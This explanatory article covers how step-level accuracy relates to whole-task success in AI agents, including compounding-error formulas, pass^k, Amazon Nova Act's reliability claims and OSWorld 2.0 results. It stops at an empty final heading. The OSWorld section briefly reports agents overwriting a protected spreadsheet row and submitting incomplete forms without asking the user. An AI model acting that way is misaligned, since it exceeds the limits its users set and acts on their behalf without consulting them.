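# Single-step and multi-step accuracy in AI agents: what frontier developers report and what the gap shows

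## Single-step accuracy, multi-step accuracy and the arithmetic that links them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools, such as a web browser or an airline's reservation system, to carry out a job through a series of actions. Developers report two kinds of figure for how well their agents work. Single-step accuracy is the share of individual steps that an agent gets right, with each step judged on its own. Multi-step accuracy is the share of whole tasks, each needing several steps, that the agent completes correctly. Multi-step accuracy is usually lower, often by a wide margin. For example, an agent can get 99 of every 100 clicks right and still fail most jobs that take a hundred clicks.

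Raising single-step accuracy to the power of the number of steps gives a first estimate of multi-step accuracy and how fast it falls as tasks grow longer. Real agents can do better or worse than this estimate, and the size of the difference depends on factors that neither accuracy figure measures, such as whether errors cluster and whether the agent can undo them.

### A flight booking, step by step

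A task is the whole job given to an agent, such as booking a flight from Boston to Chicago. A step is one unit of work within the task, such as typing the date, choosing a flight or paying. The definition of a step varies between tests, so it may be a click in one, a call to the reservation system in another and an update to a running total in a third. A turn is one exchange with the model, which receives the latest screen and replies. One reply may fill in three fields of a form, so a ten-step booking might take only four or five turns.

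A model acts through a scaffold, the software that passes it screenshots, executes its clicks, stores its notes and keeps the loop going until the job ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build agent tests, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from what it has done. In its example, the agent may finish with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

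To grade the booking, a tester sets checkpoints, which are intermediate or final conditions that a grader checks. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit per task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web agents, defines three ways to calculate it. Say the booking has three checkpoints: the right flight (with four details to verify: date, route, departure time and cabin), the right payment and the right bag. The agent gets everything correct except the date.

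- Counting only checkpoints that are right in every detail gives two out of three, or 67%.
- Averaging the fraction right within each checkpoint gives 92%.
- Pooling the individual details gives five out of six, or 83%.

Full completion is zero, and the passenger has a ticket for the wrong day.

A partial score and single-step accuracy measure different things, although they look a little alike. Checkpoints usually test the state of the agent's environment after a stretch of work. An agent might make forty clicks on the way to three checkpoints, and it could get some of them wrong and undo them later without losing credit.

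Single-step accuracy also needs a rule for scoring the steps that follow a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as correct if the agent updates its current state correctly, even if that state was already wrong. An agent that picks the wrong day and then adds the bag correctly still gets credit for the bag. Other tests avoid the problem by giving the model a correct history before every step. Either way, earlier errors don't count against later steps.

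### The independent-step model

Let p be the probability that the agent gets any one step right. The chance that it gets the first two right is p × p, the chance for three is p × p × p, and for a task of n steps

P(success) = p^n.

At 85% per step, a ten-step booking succeeds about 20% of the time. To find the longest task that the agent can do at some chosen success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. Then n × ln(p) = ln(s), and the length, which Sinha and colleagues call the horizon length H, is

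H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The lengths below are rounded to the nearest step.

| Step accuracy p | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | about 0% | 4 steps | 1 step |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

The table shows that success falls as tasks get longer, but also that small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a step-level test, which could be mistaken for noise, yet it makes the 50% length ten times longer. For small error rates, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues base their main argument on this relationship, arguing that progress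 that seems to be flattening out on short tests can still produce steady exponential growth in task length, because each doubling needs a smaller improvement in p than the last.

The formula can also be used to find the step accuracy a task requires. An agent that must complete a 50-step task nine times out of ten needs a step accuracy of about 99.8%. The formula also predicts that, whatever the value of p, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is just under a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Comparing that ratio with measured results can help show whether real agents follow the model.

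Multi-step accuracy equals single-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps only if three assumptions hold. First, the steps are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Second, accuracy is the same at every step and in every task. Third, errors are never repaired, so a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. Miranda (2026) discusses the same three assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* and concludes that the algebra is fine but the error model needs testing.

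If step errors aren't independent, the share of bookings completed without error can be far from the formula's result. For ten-step bookings at 85% step accuracy, the formula gives 20%. With the same step accuracy, 85% of bookings would be error-free if all the errors fell within the other 15%, and none would be if the errors were spread evenly, one or two to a booking.

Uneven difficulty within a task can instead make the formula overestimate success. An agent that gets nine of the ten steps in booking a flight right but always fails at the payment form has a step accuracy of 90%. The formula gives a success rate of 35%, but the actual rate is zero. Accuracy can also fall during a run, as Sinha and colleagues found when they made simple tasks longer. Long tasks then succeed less often than accuracy on the early steps would suggest.

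Repair matters most for long tasks. Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a process that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10% per step. The share of runs on track then settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), about 91%, however long the task is. With no repair, it would be 37% after 100 steps and would keep falling. Miranda offers this model as a hypothesis to fit against data, but the example shows how a modest ability to recover can remove the exponential decline.

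*UItron* (2025), a paper on an open-source agent that operates phone and computer screens, contains one of the few clean comparisons between the formula and measured task accuracy. Annotators recorded 545 correct steps from 109 tasks in Chinese phone apps, an average of five steps per task, and the researchers scored five models on these recordings both by step and by whole task. The best model got 84.1% of steps and 47.4% of tasks right, where p^5 gives 42%. The weakest got 75.1% and 22.4%, where p^5 gives 24%. For the other three, the formula is off by less than two points. The fit is good partly because a task counted only if every action matched the recording, so models could not recover from mistakes.

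Success rates were higher when models worked on live phones instead of recordings. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a rival model in the comparison, completed 29.3% of tasks on the recordings and 38.9% live. *UItron* attributes such gains to agents going back to fix their mistakes. This is plausible, but the live test included only 86 of the tasks. It also used another AI model as the judge and accepted any route to the goal, so some of the difference probably comes from looser grading.

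The formula fits an older comparison much worse. In *Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of tasks on real websites that average 7.3 actions each, one of the strongest models got 52.0% of steps right and completed 5.2% of tasks. The formula predicts a completion rate below 1%. The averages cover tasks of very different length and difficulty, and the short, easy ones raise the completion rate well above what the formula gives for an average task. A smaller version of the same model got fewer steps right (50.3%) but completed more tasks (7.1%).

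### LeCun's argument and the reply to it

The formula became well known through a dispute about language models in general. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at New York University and Meta, argued in March 2023 that models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time are bound to go wrong in long texts. He was speaking at a public NYU debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Better training can make e smaller but not zero. LeCun (2024) gave the same equation on a slide from a talk at Harvard a year later and added that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

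Commenters disputed the third assumption. In a comment on the essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed to models that reason in text before they answer. Such a model can write down a wrong result, then detect the error and correct it before answering. The probability of error rises and then falls, which would be impossible if errors only accumulated.

LeCun's defenders in the same discussion had a better argument than the equation alone. A model that imitates human text has seen few examples of the kind of mistakes it makes. In a chess commentary, it may write that the queen has been captured when it has not. It then continues as if that were true, and each further sentence takes it further from anything in its training data. One error therefore makes others more likely, which is a reason to expect outcomes worse than (1 − e)^n. How often this happens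 is an empirical question and depends on how the developer has trained the model to handle its own mistakes.

Independence has not fared well either. LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that tokens are far from equal. Roughly 9% of them depend on distant context, and the rest follow almost automatically from what stands just before. They replace the single error rate with two:

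P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower rate for the others. In a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones, a 1% error rate on the key tokens and almost none elsewhere gives about a 40% chance of a fully correct text. A 1% rate on every token gives 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured all three quantities together on one benchmark, so the equation is a reinterpretation of other people's results and has not had a direct test.

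LeCun's numbers don't apply directly to agents, because his n counts tokens and an agent's n counts steps. A single step may take hundreds of tokens, many of which could differ without affecting the click that follows. The form of his argument still applies, and so do its weak points. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat independent compounding as a useful null model for measuring departures, and say that it is not a confirmed law. Some of the departures they describe are discouraging. In one long-running simulation of a vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and seldom recovered.

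### More steps in one run, more runs of one task

Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so testers often run the same task several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, for customer-service agents. If an agent books the flight correctly in 75% of attempts, then over three independent attempts pass@3 is 1 − 0.25^3, about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75^3, about 42%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try three patches and keep the one that works. An airline's customer gets only one attempt, and the airline wants the next customer to get the same result, so pass^k is the better guide for customer service.

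In practice a tester has n runs of a task, c of them successful, and estimates both measures by counting:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With three successes in four runs, there are six possible pairs of runs. Three of the pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. All six contain at least one, so pass@2 is 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a condition that is easy to overlook: the tester must reset the environment between runs. If the first run buys the last seat on the plane, the second run is no longer the same task.

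Averages can mislead here, as they do with steps. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one of a test's two tasks and succeeds half the time at the other. Its average is 75%, but its pass^3 is the mean of 100% and 12.5%, about 56%, not the 42% in the example above. Each task's success rate has to be raised to the power k before averaging, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does for its 507 business tasks. In the retail part of *τ-bench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power would have given 2%. GPT-4o evidently succeeded consistently on some tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others.

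Recent models still show a wide gap between the two measures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on one group of 48 tasks. These rates correspond to 26 tasks solved at least once in three attempts and 15 solved every time, so the model solved 11 tasks in some attempts but not all.

p^n describes what happens when a single run has more steps, while pass^k describes what happens when someone repeats a task of the same length. People often confuse the two because both raise a probability to a power. They are interchangeable in the independent-step model, where three flawless runs of a ten-step booking are exactly as likely as one flawless run of 30 steps. With real agents they differ, because a mistake in one booking has no effect on the next, but a mistake at step 4 of a long run is still on the screen and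 in the text that the model reads at step 25. There it may cause further errors, or the agent may notice and correct it. A high pass^8 is therefore a good sign of consistency but weak evidence of success on tasks eight times as long.

### Why two published figures are rarely a matched pair

This arithmetic requires a step score and a task score for the same work, but developers seldom publish both. APIFlow-Bench was built to provide both by testing the same subtasks alone and in chains. More often, a reader has scores from two separate tests, which can differ in several ways.

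Results reported under the same benchmark name may cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop computer work, but only for an offline subset of 82 of the 108 tasks. One of the 82 failed during setup and counted as a zero in the averages.

Definitions of a step vary. *Bel* (2026) describes a scoring script that came with an agent called GUI-R1. The script leaves out steps such as waiting, going back or declaring the task finished. For the remaining steps, it accepts any point within a distance of 14% of the screen from the correct one and ignores the name of the action, so hovering over a button counts the same as clicking it. This kind of step score gives little evidence of whether an agent can stop at the right time, and an agent that stops too early fails the task.

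*GUI-Libra* (2026) explains mathematically why matching recorded steps can be an unreliable guide to success on live tasks. A recording contains only one action at each step, even where several would be valid, so a valid click can count as wrong and make the step score too low. But the recording also contains only the screens that a competent person reached. A live agent that has made a mistake may see screens that aren't in the recording, and the step score may be much too high for those.

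Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic describes a booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the test marked it as a failure. Chen and colleagues cite the opposite error in *τ-bench*, where the grader counted some empty responses as successes. Either kind of error changes the task score but not a step score taken from a different test.

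The scaffold and the number of attempts also affect the gap between single-step and multi-step accuracy. A scaffold that saves progress and retries failed actions may let the same model finish longer tasks without making it any better at a single step. If the task score takes the best of three attempts and the step score comes from one attempt, the two scores can be close, and the agent will appear to lose little accuracy over a long task.

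The web-browsing part of *AgentBench* (2023), an early test of language models as agents, used step success as its main measure because even the best models completed only a single-digit percentage of whole tasks. This was reasonable for comparing weak models, since task scores between 1% and 7% separate them poorly. But readers who saw only the step scores could not tell that the agents almost never completed a whole task.

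## Amazon Nova Act: publishing the accuracy of single actions

In March 2025 Amazon released a research preview of Nova Act, an AI model that operates a web browser, and a software kit for building agents with the model. Amazon led its announcement with how accurately the model performs single actions. It gave scores on three tests for Nova Act and two competitors, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's computer-use agent.

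| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | 0.939 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | 0.879 | 0.854 | 0.806 |
| GroundUI Web | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.823 |

Amazon claimed "best-in-class performance" on tests like these, although both competitors beat Nova Act on GroundUI Web. Amazon measured all three models itself, using simple prompts such as "click on" plus the element's name. Other prompts didn't raise the scores, but Amazon acknowledged that more work on the prompts might. It also reported over 90% on internal tests of features that other models handle poorly, such as date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups, but didn't say how many cases those tests contained.

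Amazon focused on single actions for a practical reason. It reported that the best agents at the time completed 30% to 60% of high-level web tasks and needed constant supervision, so its kit lets developers divide a workflow into "atomic commands", such as searching or checking out, and put ordinary Python code between them to check a result or enter a password. The accuracy of each command is useful to know because the developer's code sets the order of the steps and can stop the run when a check fails. But one of Amazon's examples was an agent that orders a salad for delivery every Tuesday with nobody watching, and its success depends on the whole sequence of steps.

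### One element on one screen

ScreenSpot contains 1,272 tasks on phone, desktop and web screens. The model receives one screenshot and an instruction, such as "set font size to 50", and answers with a point on the screen. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the right element. Amazon used the web portion, which has separate scores for text elements and icons. GroundUI Web tests the same skill on a wider mix of web elements.

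The test ends with the click, so the model doesn't have to work out that the font size was the next thing to change, notice that a menu failed to open, or decide that the job is finished. In *AndroidDaily*, a test of phone agents, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that tests of this type only weakly capture coordination over several steps and recovery from errors.

If Nova Act had to make ten such clicks, each with an independent 0.939 chance of being right, it would get all ten right with probability 0.939^10, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% for OpenAI's agent, so Nova Act's lead of four to six points on one click grows to 18 to 24 points on ten. If five of the ten clicks were on icons, Nova Act's chance would drop to 38%.

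These percentages illustrate how errors multiply and are not forecasts of how often Nova Act would finish a ten-click job. In a real job, some clicks are harder than others, the agent may be able to undo a wrong one, and some steps involve typing, scrolling or waiting, which ScreenSpot doesn't cover. The 53% falls within Amazon's range of 30% to 60% for whole web tasks only by coincidence, since those tasks vary in length and require much more than clicking.

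Later results show that once most models do well on these tests, the scores are a poor guide to performance on whole tasks. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of screen-operating models from the Chinese company StepFun, lists scores on a corrected edition of ScreenSpot and on the desktop test OSWorld-Verified. UI-TARS-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B score 94.2% and 94.0% on ScreenSpot, but they complete 42.5% and 26.2% of the desktop tasks.

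### Recorded sessions and live runs

A more demanding step-level test uses recordings of people doing whole tasks. At each step, the model receives the task, the current screenshot and a list of the actions so far, and predicts the next action. The model must choose what to do as well as where to click, but it never operates a device. *GoClick* (2026), a paper on a small model for locating screen elements, defines the step success rate in the usual way, as the share of steps where every part of the predicted action matches the recording.

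Suppose a person booked a flight for 15 March and the agent, replaying the session, picks 14 March. It loses credit for that step, but the next screenshot comes from the person's session and shows 15 March, so the agent continues from a correct state. In a live run, the page would show 14 March, and unless the agent noticed the mistake, it would go on to choose a seat and pay for a flight on the wrong day.

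Developers use recordings because tests on them are easy to run and repeat. A live test needs working accounts and devices, somebody to reset them between runs, and a way to judge the outcome.

### Why errors can grow with the square of task length

Robotics researchers studied what happens after an agent's first mistake well before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's choices. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of such an agent's mistakes is bounded by a quantity that grows with the square of the task length. Let T be the number of steps and ε the agent's average error rate in situations that the expert encountered. Let J be the total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of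 Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the agent encounters only the kinds of situations that the expert did, so its chance of making a mistake somewhere in a run of T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be in a situation that no recording covers, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes. Multiplying Tε by T gives a bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple that number. The total can't exceed one mistake per step, so the bound stops being informative at 1/ε steps, which is 100 steps for an error rate of 1%.

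Ross and colleagues cite an example where this kind of growth does occur. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and in training it always receives the correct previous item. Its mistakes follow the same formula as a chain of yes-or-no answers in which a mistake carries forward until a second one cancels it. With a 1% error rate, the formula gives an average of 0.52 wrong items in a sequence of ten and 1.86 in a sequence of twenty. If the learner always received the correct previous item, as in training, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

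The theorem bounds the number of mistakes, whereas p^n estimates the chance of making none, so the theorem doesn't imply that whole-task success falls faster than p^n. An agent that makes no mistakes stays in situations the expert also encountered, which makes accuracy on recorded steps a reasonable basis for estimating how often flawless runs occur. That accuracy gives almost no information about runs with mistakes, though the agent might still recover and complete the task in some of them.

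How quickly errors accumulate depends on whether the agent can recover. It can correct a wrong date before it pays, but it may have no way to undo a non-refundable purchase. In a second theorem, Ross and colleagues measure ε in the situations the agent reaches. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over right after it, the extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert could get back on track within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to task length. An agent can learn such recoveries if the expert shows it what to do in the situations it reaches, and Ross and colleagues proposed a training method based on this idea. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, being able to consult the expert gives no advantage over learning from recordings alone.

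The bound doesn't apply directly to today's agents, because developers also train them in other ways, but Amazon drew a similar conclusion about training. It argued in its launch post that agents need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as well as training on demonstrations. *Amazon Nova Act*, a service card that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, wrote for customers, says that this training encourages the model to recover when something unexpected happens during a run.

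### Phone agents tested both ways

Two phone tests include both recorded steps and live tasks. For *AndroidLens*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 571 long tasks in Chinese and English apps, averaging 26 steps. They scored agents on the recordings twice, once with only the overall task and once with an instruction for each step as well. They then ran eight agents on real phones, using a random sample of 110 tasks and allowing up to 50 steps per attempt. An AI model judged which milestones each agent reached, and a task counted as complete only if the agent reached all of them. The table shows results for three of the agents.

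| Agent | Recorded steps, task only | Recorded steps, with step instructions | Live milestones reached | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-E | 50.0% | 75.0% | 50.5% | 12.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.2% | 77.2% | 46.3% | 10.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 51.2% | 81.3% | 40.1% | 5.5% |

Step instructions raise the scores by 23 to 30 points. ScreenSpot provides such an instruction with every item, so it doesn't test whether a model knows what to do next, which is a large part of the difficulty. Locating the element is also hard in crowded commercial apps. When the right action was a click, UI-TARS-1.5-7B chose to click 94% of the time but hit the correct element only 62% of the time.

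UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 11 of the 110 live tasks. If steps were independent, its chance of completing a 26-step task would be practically zero at 54.2% accuracy per step and about 0.1% at 77.2%. Its average progress through a task's milestones was 23% on the recordings and 46% on the phones. Cao and colleagues credit retries and corrections for agents' better progress on live tasks. Stricter grading of the recordings may explain part of the difference, although Cao and colleagues accepted some alternative routes. Even with retries, agents that landed on an unexpected page often became confused or got stuck in loops, and average progress fell as tasks got longer.

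Recorded and live scores can rank models differently, as they did on AndroidDaily, StepFun's own phone test. The first version, in the *Step-GUI Technical Report*, had 3,146 recorded actions and 235 live tasks. Step-GUI-8B got 89.9% of the recorded actions right and UI-TARS-1.5 got 67.7%, but Step-GUI-8B completed fewer live tasks (52.5% compared with 56.6%).

The scores for each type of action suggest one reason. On clicks, the two models were only four points apart. Most of UI-TARS-1.5's deficit came from two less common types. It scored 25% on the command that opens an app and zero on one called INFO, where Step-GUI-8B scored 99% and 86%. Step-GUI-8B had an advantage if its training used the same set of commands as the test, whereas live tasks offer other ways to reach the same result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse on the recordings, with 10.9% overall and 5.6% on clicks, yet it had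 the highest OSWorld-Verified score in the same report. StepFun attributes the low scores of general-purpose models to unfamiliarity with Chinese apps. Claude's click score is so low that a mismatch in how the model expresses screen positions may also have contributed.

The four-point difference in the live results, on 235 tasks, could have been chance. Sui and colleagues' later version has 350 live tasks in 94 commercial apps, on which UI-TARS-1.5 led by 42.3% to 29.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 62.0%. From the logs, Sui and colleagues concluded that recovery from errors explains much of the gap between the leading general-purpose models and the specialized ones, and more of it than accuracy at locating elements does. When a page loaded slowly or a pop-up appeared, the general-purpose models were better at backtracking or replanning, while the specialized models tended to continue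 down the wrong path or repeat themselves.

The live scores depend on an AI judge and are probably a little high. In a check of 879 runs, the judge passed 274 and human reviewers passed 213.

### Amazon's later claim of 90% reliability

Amazon soon began making claims about whole workflows. In July 2025, Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* reported "90%+ end-to-end reliability" on early business customers' use cases, which ranged from software testing to filling in complex forms. In December, when Nova Act became generally available, Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* gave 90% for workflows such as updating a customer record in a sales database. The press release from Amazon (2025) limited the figure to workflows "built by early customers". AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* claimed "over 90% task reliability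 at scale" without that limit.

The new figure is a far stronger claim than the similar "over 90%" from March, which was for capabilities such as picking a date. A workflow of ten independent actions would need about 99% reliability per action to succeed 90% of the time.

AWS doesn't say in the announcements how many customers, workflows or runs the 90% covers, how many steps the workflows had or who judged the results. It also doesn't say whether a retry or a handover to a person counted as success. In the service card, AWS defines a successful workflow as one that follows the instructions, has no errors requiring manual intervention and meets safety, fairness and reliability standards, but it doesn't link that definition to the 90% figure. It tells customers to measure reliability themselves, because they know best what success means for their workflows. Evaluation scores are averages,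 typically over five runs, and a task can have at most 100 steps.

The 90% success rate is probably also higher because early customers chose workflows they expected to suit Nova Act and could revise the instructions until they worked. One early customer, Amazon's satellite internet business, uses the agent for the first run of a software test and then replays the recorded actions without AI. Counting those replays would raise the success rate without measuring how well the agent works. The 90% figure could still be correct, but it may reflect refined workflows more closely than a new customer's first attempt.

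The July post also describes a benefits registration in which a single instruction led to "93 reliable agent steps". If errors were independent, an agent would need about 99.9% accuracy per step to complete runs of that length 90% of the time. Amazon doesn't say how often the registration succeeds, so the example shows that such a run is possible, not that it is dependable.

Whether 90% reliability is enough depends on the consequences of the failures. VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act* quotes a remark from the March launch that if an agent asked to update a record deleted the database one time in ten, people would probably never use it again. Sola Systems, a customer in the December post, says that it runs critical processes "where errors aren't acceptable" hundreds of thousands of times a month. At 90% reliability, 10,000 of every 100,000 runs would fail. Sola must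 therefore have a much higher success rate or some way to catch failures, but the post doesn't say which.

The December post also says that Nova Act outperformed other models on WorkArena L1 and REAL Bench, two public tests that score whole browser tasks, and it links to the methodology. Other developers can run those tests, but not the customers' workflows.

### How far agents run before a person steps in

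Other companies also limit how many steps their agents take before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study led from UC Berkeley, surveyed people who build agents and analyzed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of 20 separate case studies, the team had laid out the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. The teams said they limit steps because problems are complex, plans vary from run to run and long runs take time.

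Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through Berkeley events, online groups and their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. The answers date from July to October 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. A task can also have more steps than the agent takes before a person intervenes, because the person may approve one stretch of work and let the agent start on the next.

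These check-ins lower the accuracy an agent needs at each step. If the person catches and corrects any mistakes, the agent starts the next stretch from a correct state, as it does at every step of a recorded test. To succeed on 90% of stretches, an agent needs about 99% step accuracy when each stretch is ten steps long, but about 97% when it is four. A 100-step job would then require ten reviews for ten-step stretches or 25 for four-step ones, which might take longer than doing the work by hand.

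## OSWorld 2.0: partial credit and full completion in Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

Most of the builders in Pan and colleagues' survey let an agent take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. OSWorld 2.0, a test released in June 2026, gives agents office jobs that take hundreds of steps, with nobody correcting their mistakes along the way. Each run gets a partial score and a full-completion result, and the two are far apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, earned an average of 77.9% of the credit per task but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. A developer that reports only partial credit gives a very different impression from one that reports both figures.

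### A reimbursement claim with dozens of checks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes 108 tasks built at XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to find the right account codes, takes the amounts from a messy set of receipts, checks them against email and bank records, and copies employee details from an old report. While it works, an email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. An AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

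A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original. Agents do well on the short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition of the original test.

When a run ends, a grading program inspects the files, applications and websites as the agent left them. It scores an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, which carry different weights, and ignores the order in which the agent satisfied them. An AI model answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist to judge things that ordinary code can't easily assess, such as whether an edited image meets the requirements. These judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. Yuan and colleagues call full completion "binary", and Anthropic calls it the "strict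 pass rate".

The grader checks only the end state, so the partial score doesn't measure how many of the 318 calls were correct. Single-screen tests, such as those in Amazon's Nova Act launch, come closer.

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models with a limit of 500 turns per task. In the table, "batched" means the model could send several actions in one turn.

| Agent | Partial score | Full completion | Tool calls per task |
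|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 54.8% | 20.6% | 482 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 49.5% | 13.0% | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per turn | 49.3% | 18.5% | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per turn | 49.1% | 13.9% | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 48.9% | 18.2% | 597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per turn | 41.5% | 8.3% | 253 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per turn | 22.3% | 4.6% | 327 |

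Four of these agents have partial scores within a point of each other, but their full-completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5% (14 to 20 tasks). Some of that spread is probably chance. The agents also earned their credit in different ways. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, while Opus 4.7, with one action per turn, scored zero on 31%. On the tasks they partly completed, GPT-5.5 must have averaged about 54% and Opus 4.7 about 64%.

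Full completion fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those in the 137-to-163-minute range, and no plotted model completed any longer task. Yuan and colleagues write that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks, but another of their analyses makes this doubtful. Across five models, the average partial score was below 30% on 76% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours. The average was also below 30% on 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, so length was not the only difficulty.

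Yuan and colleagues also argue that extra computation raises partial scores but does little for full completion. Their comparison between models suggests the opposite, since Opus 4.8 wrote six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5 and had a larger lead in full completion (8 points) than in partial score (5 points). Two runs of Sonnet 4.6 support the claim better. Steel.dev, a website that tracks published scores, lists 33.9% partial and 9.3% full for a run with medium reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the partial score rose to 41.5%, but the agent completed one fewer task.

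### Why agents leave tasks unfinished

After examining the agents' runs, Yuan and colleagues concluded that the agents failed mainly because they lost track of what the task required, rather than because they clicked badly or couldn't write code.

Agents dropped constraints stated in the instructions, such as a file format or a naming rule, and missed information that arrived partway through a task. In a purchase-approval task, a chat message changes one of the rules while the agent is busy with a different request, and a later message revises the budget and the permitted vendors. Many agents kept following the old rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals.

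Some agents guessed or proceeded with missing information when they should have asked the user. In one task, an application for a student visa document lacks financial evidence. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete form without asking the user for the evidence.

Agents also skipped verification. In the expense task, one agent read the account-code rules, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the claim, but didn't check that what it submitted was correct. Such claims could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents.

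A few failures had more to do with timing. On a hotel booking page, an advertisement drifts across the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. This kind of problem helps explain why some tasks that are easy for people, like closing this ad, are hard for agents.

Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing errors. Yuan and colleagues see this as a clear opportunity and expect more self-checking to bring large gains on long tasks. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by making an agent check more. The low share could also mean that agents rarely notice their mistakes, in which case extra time for repairs would help little.

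### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

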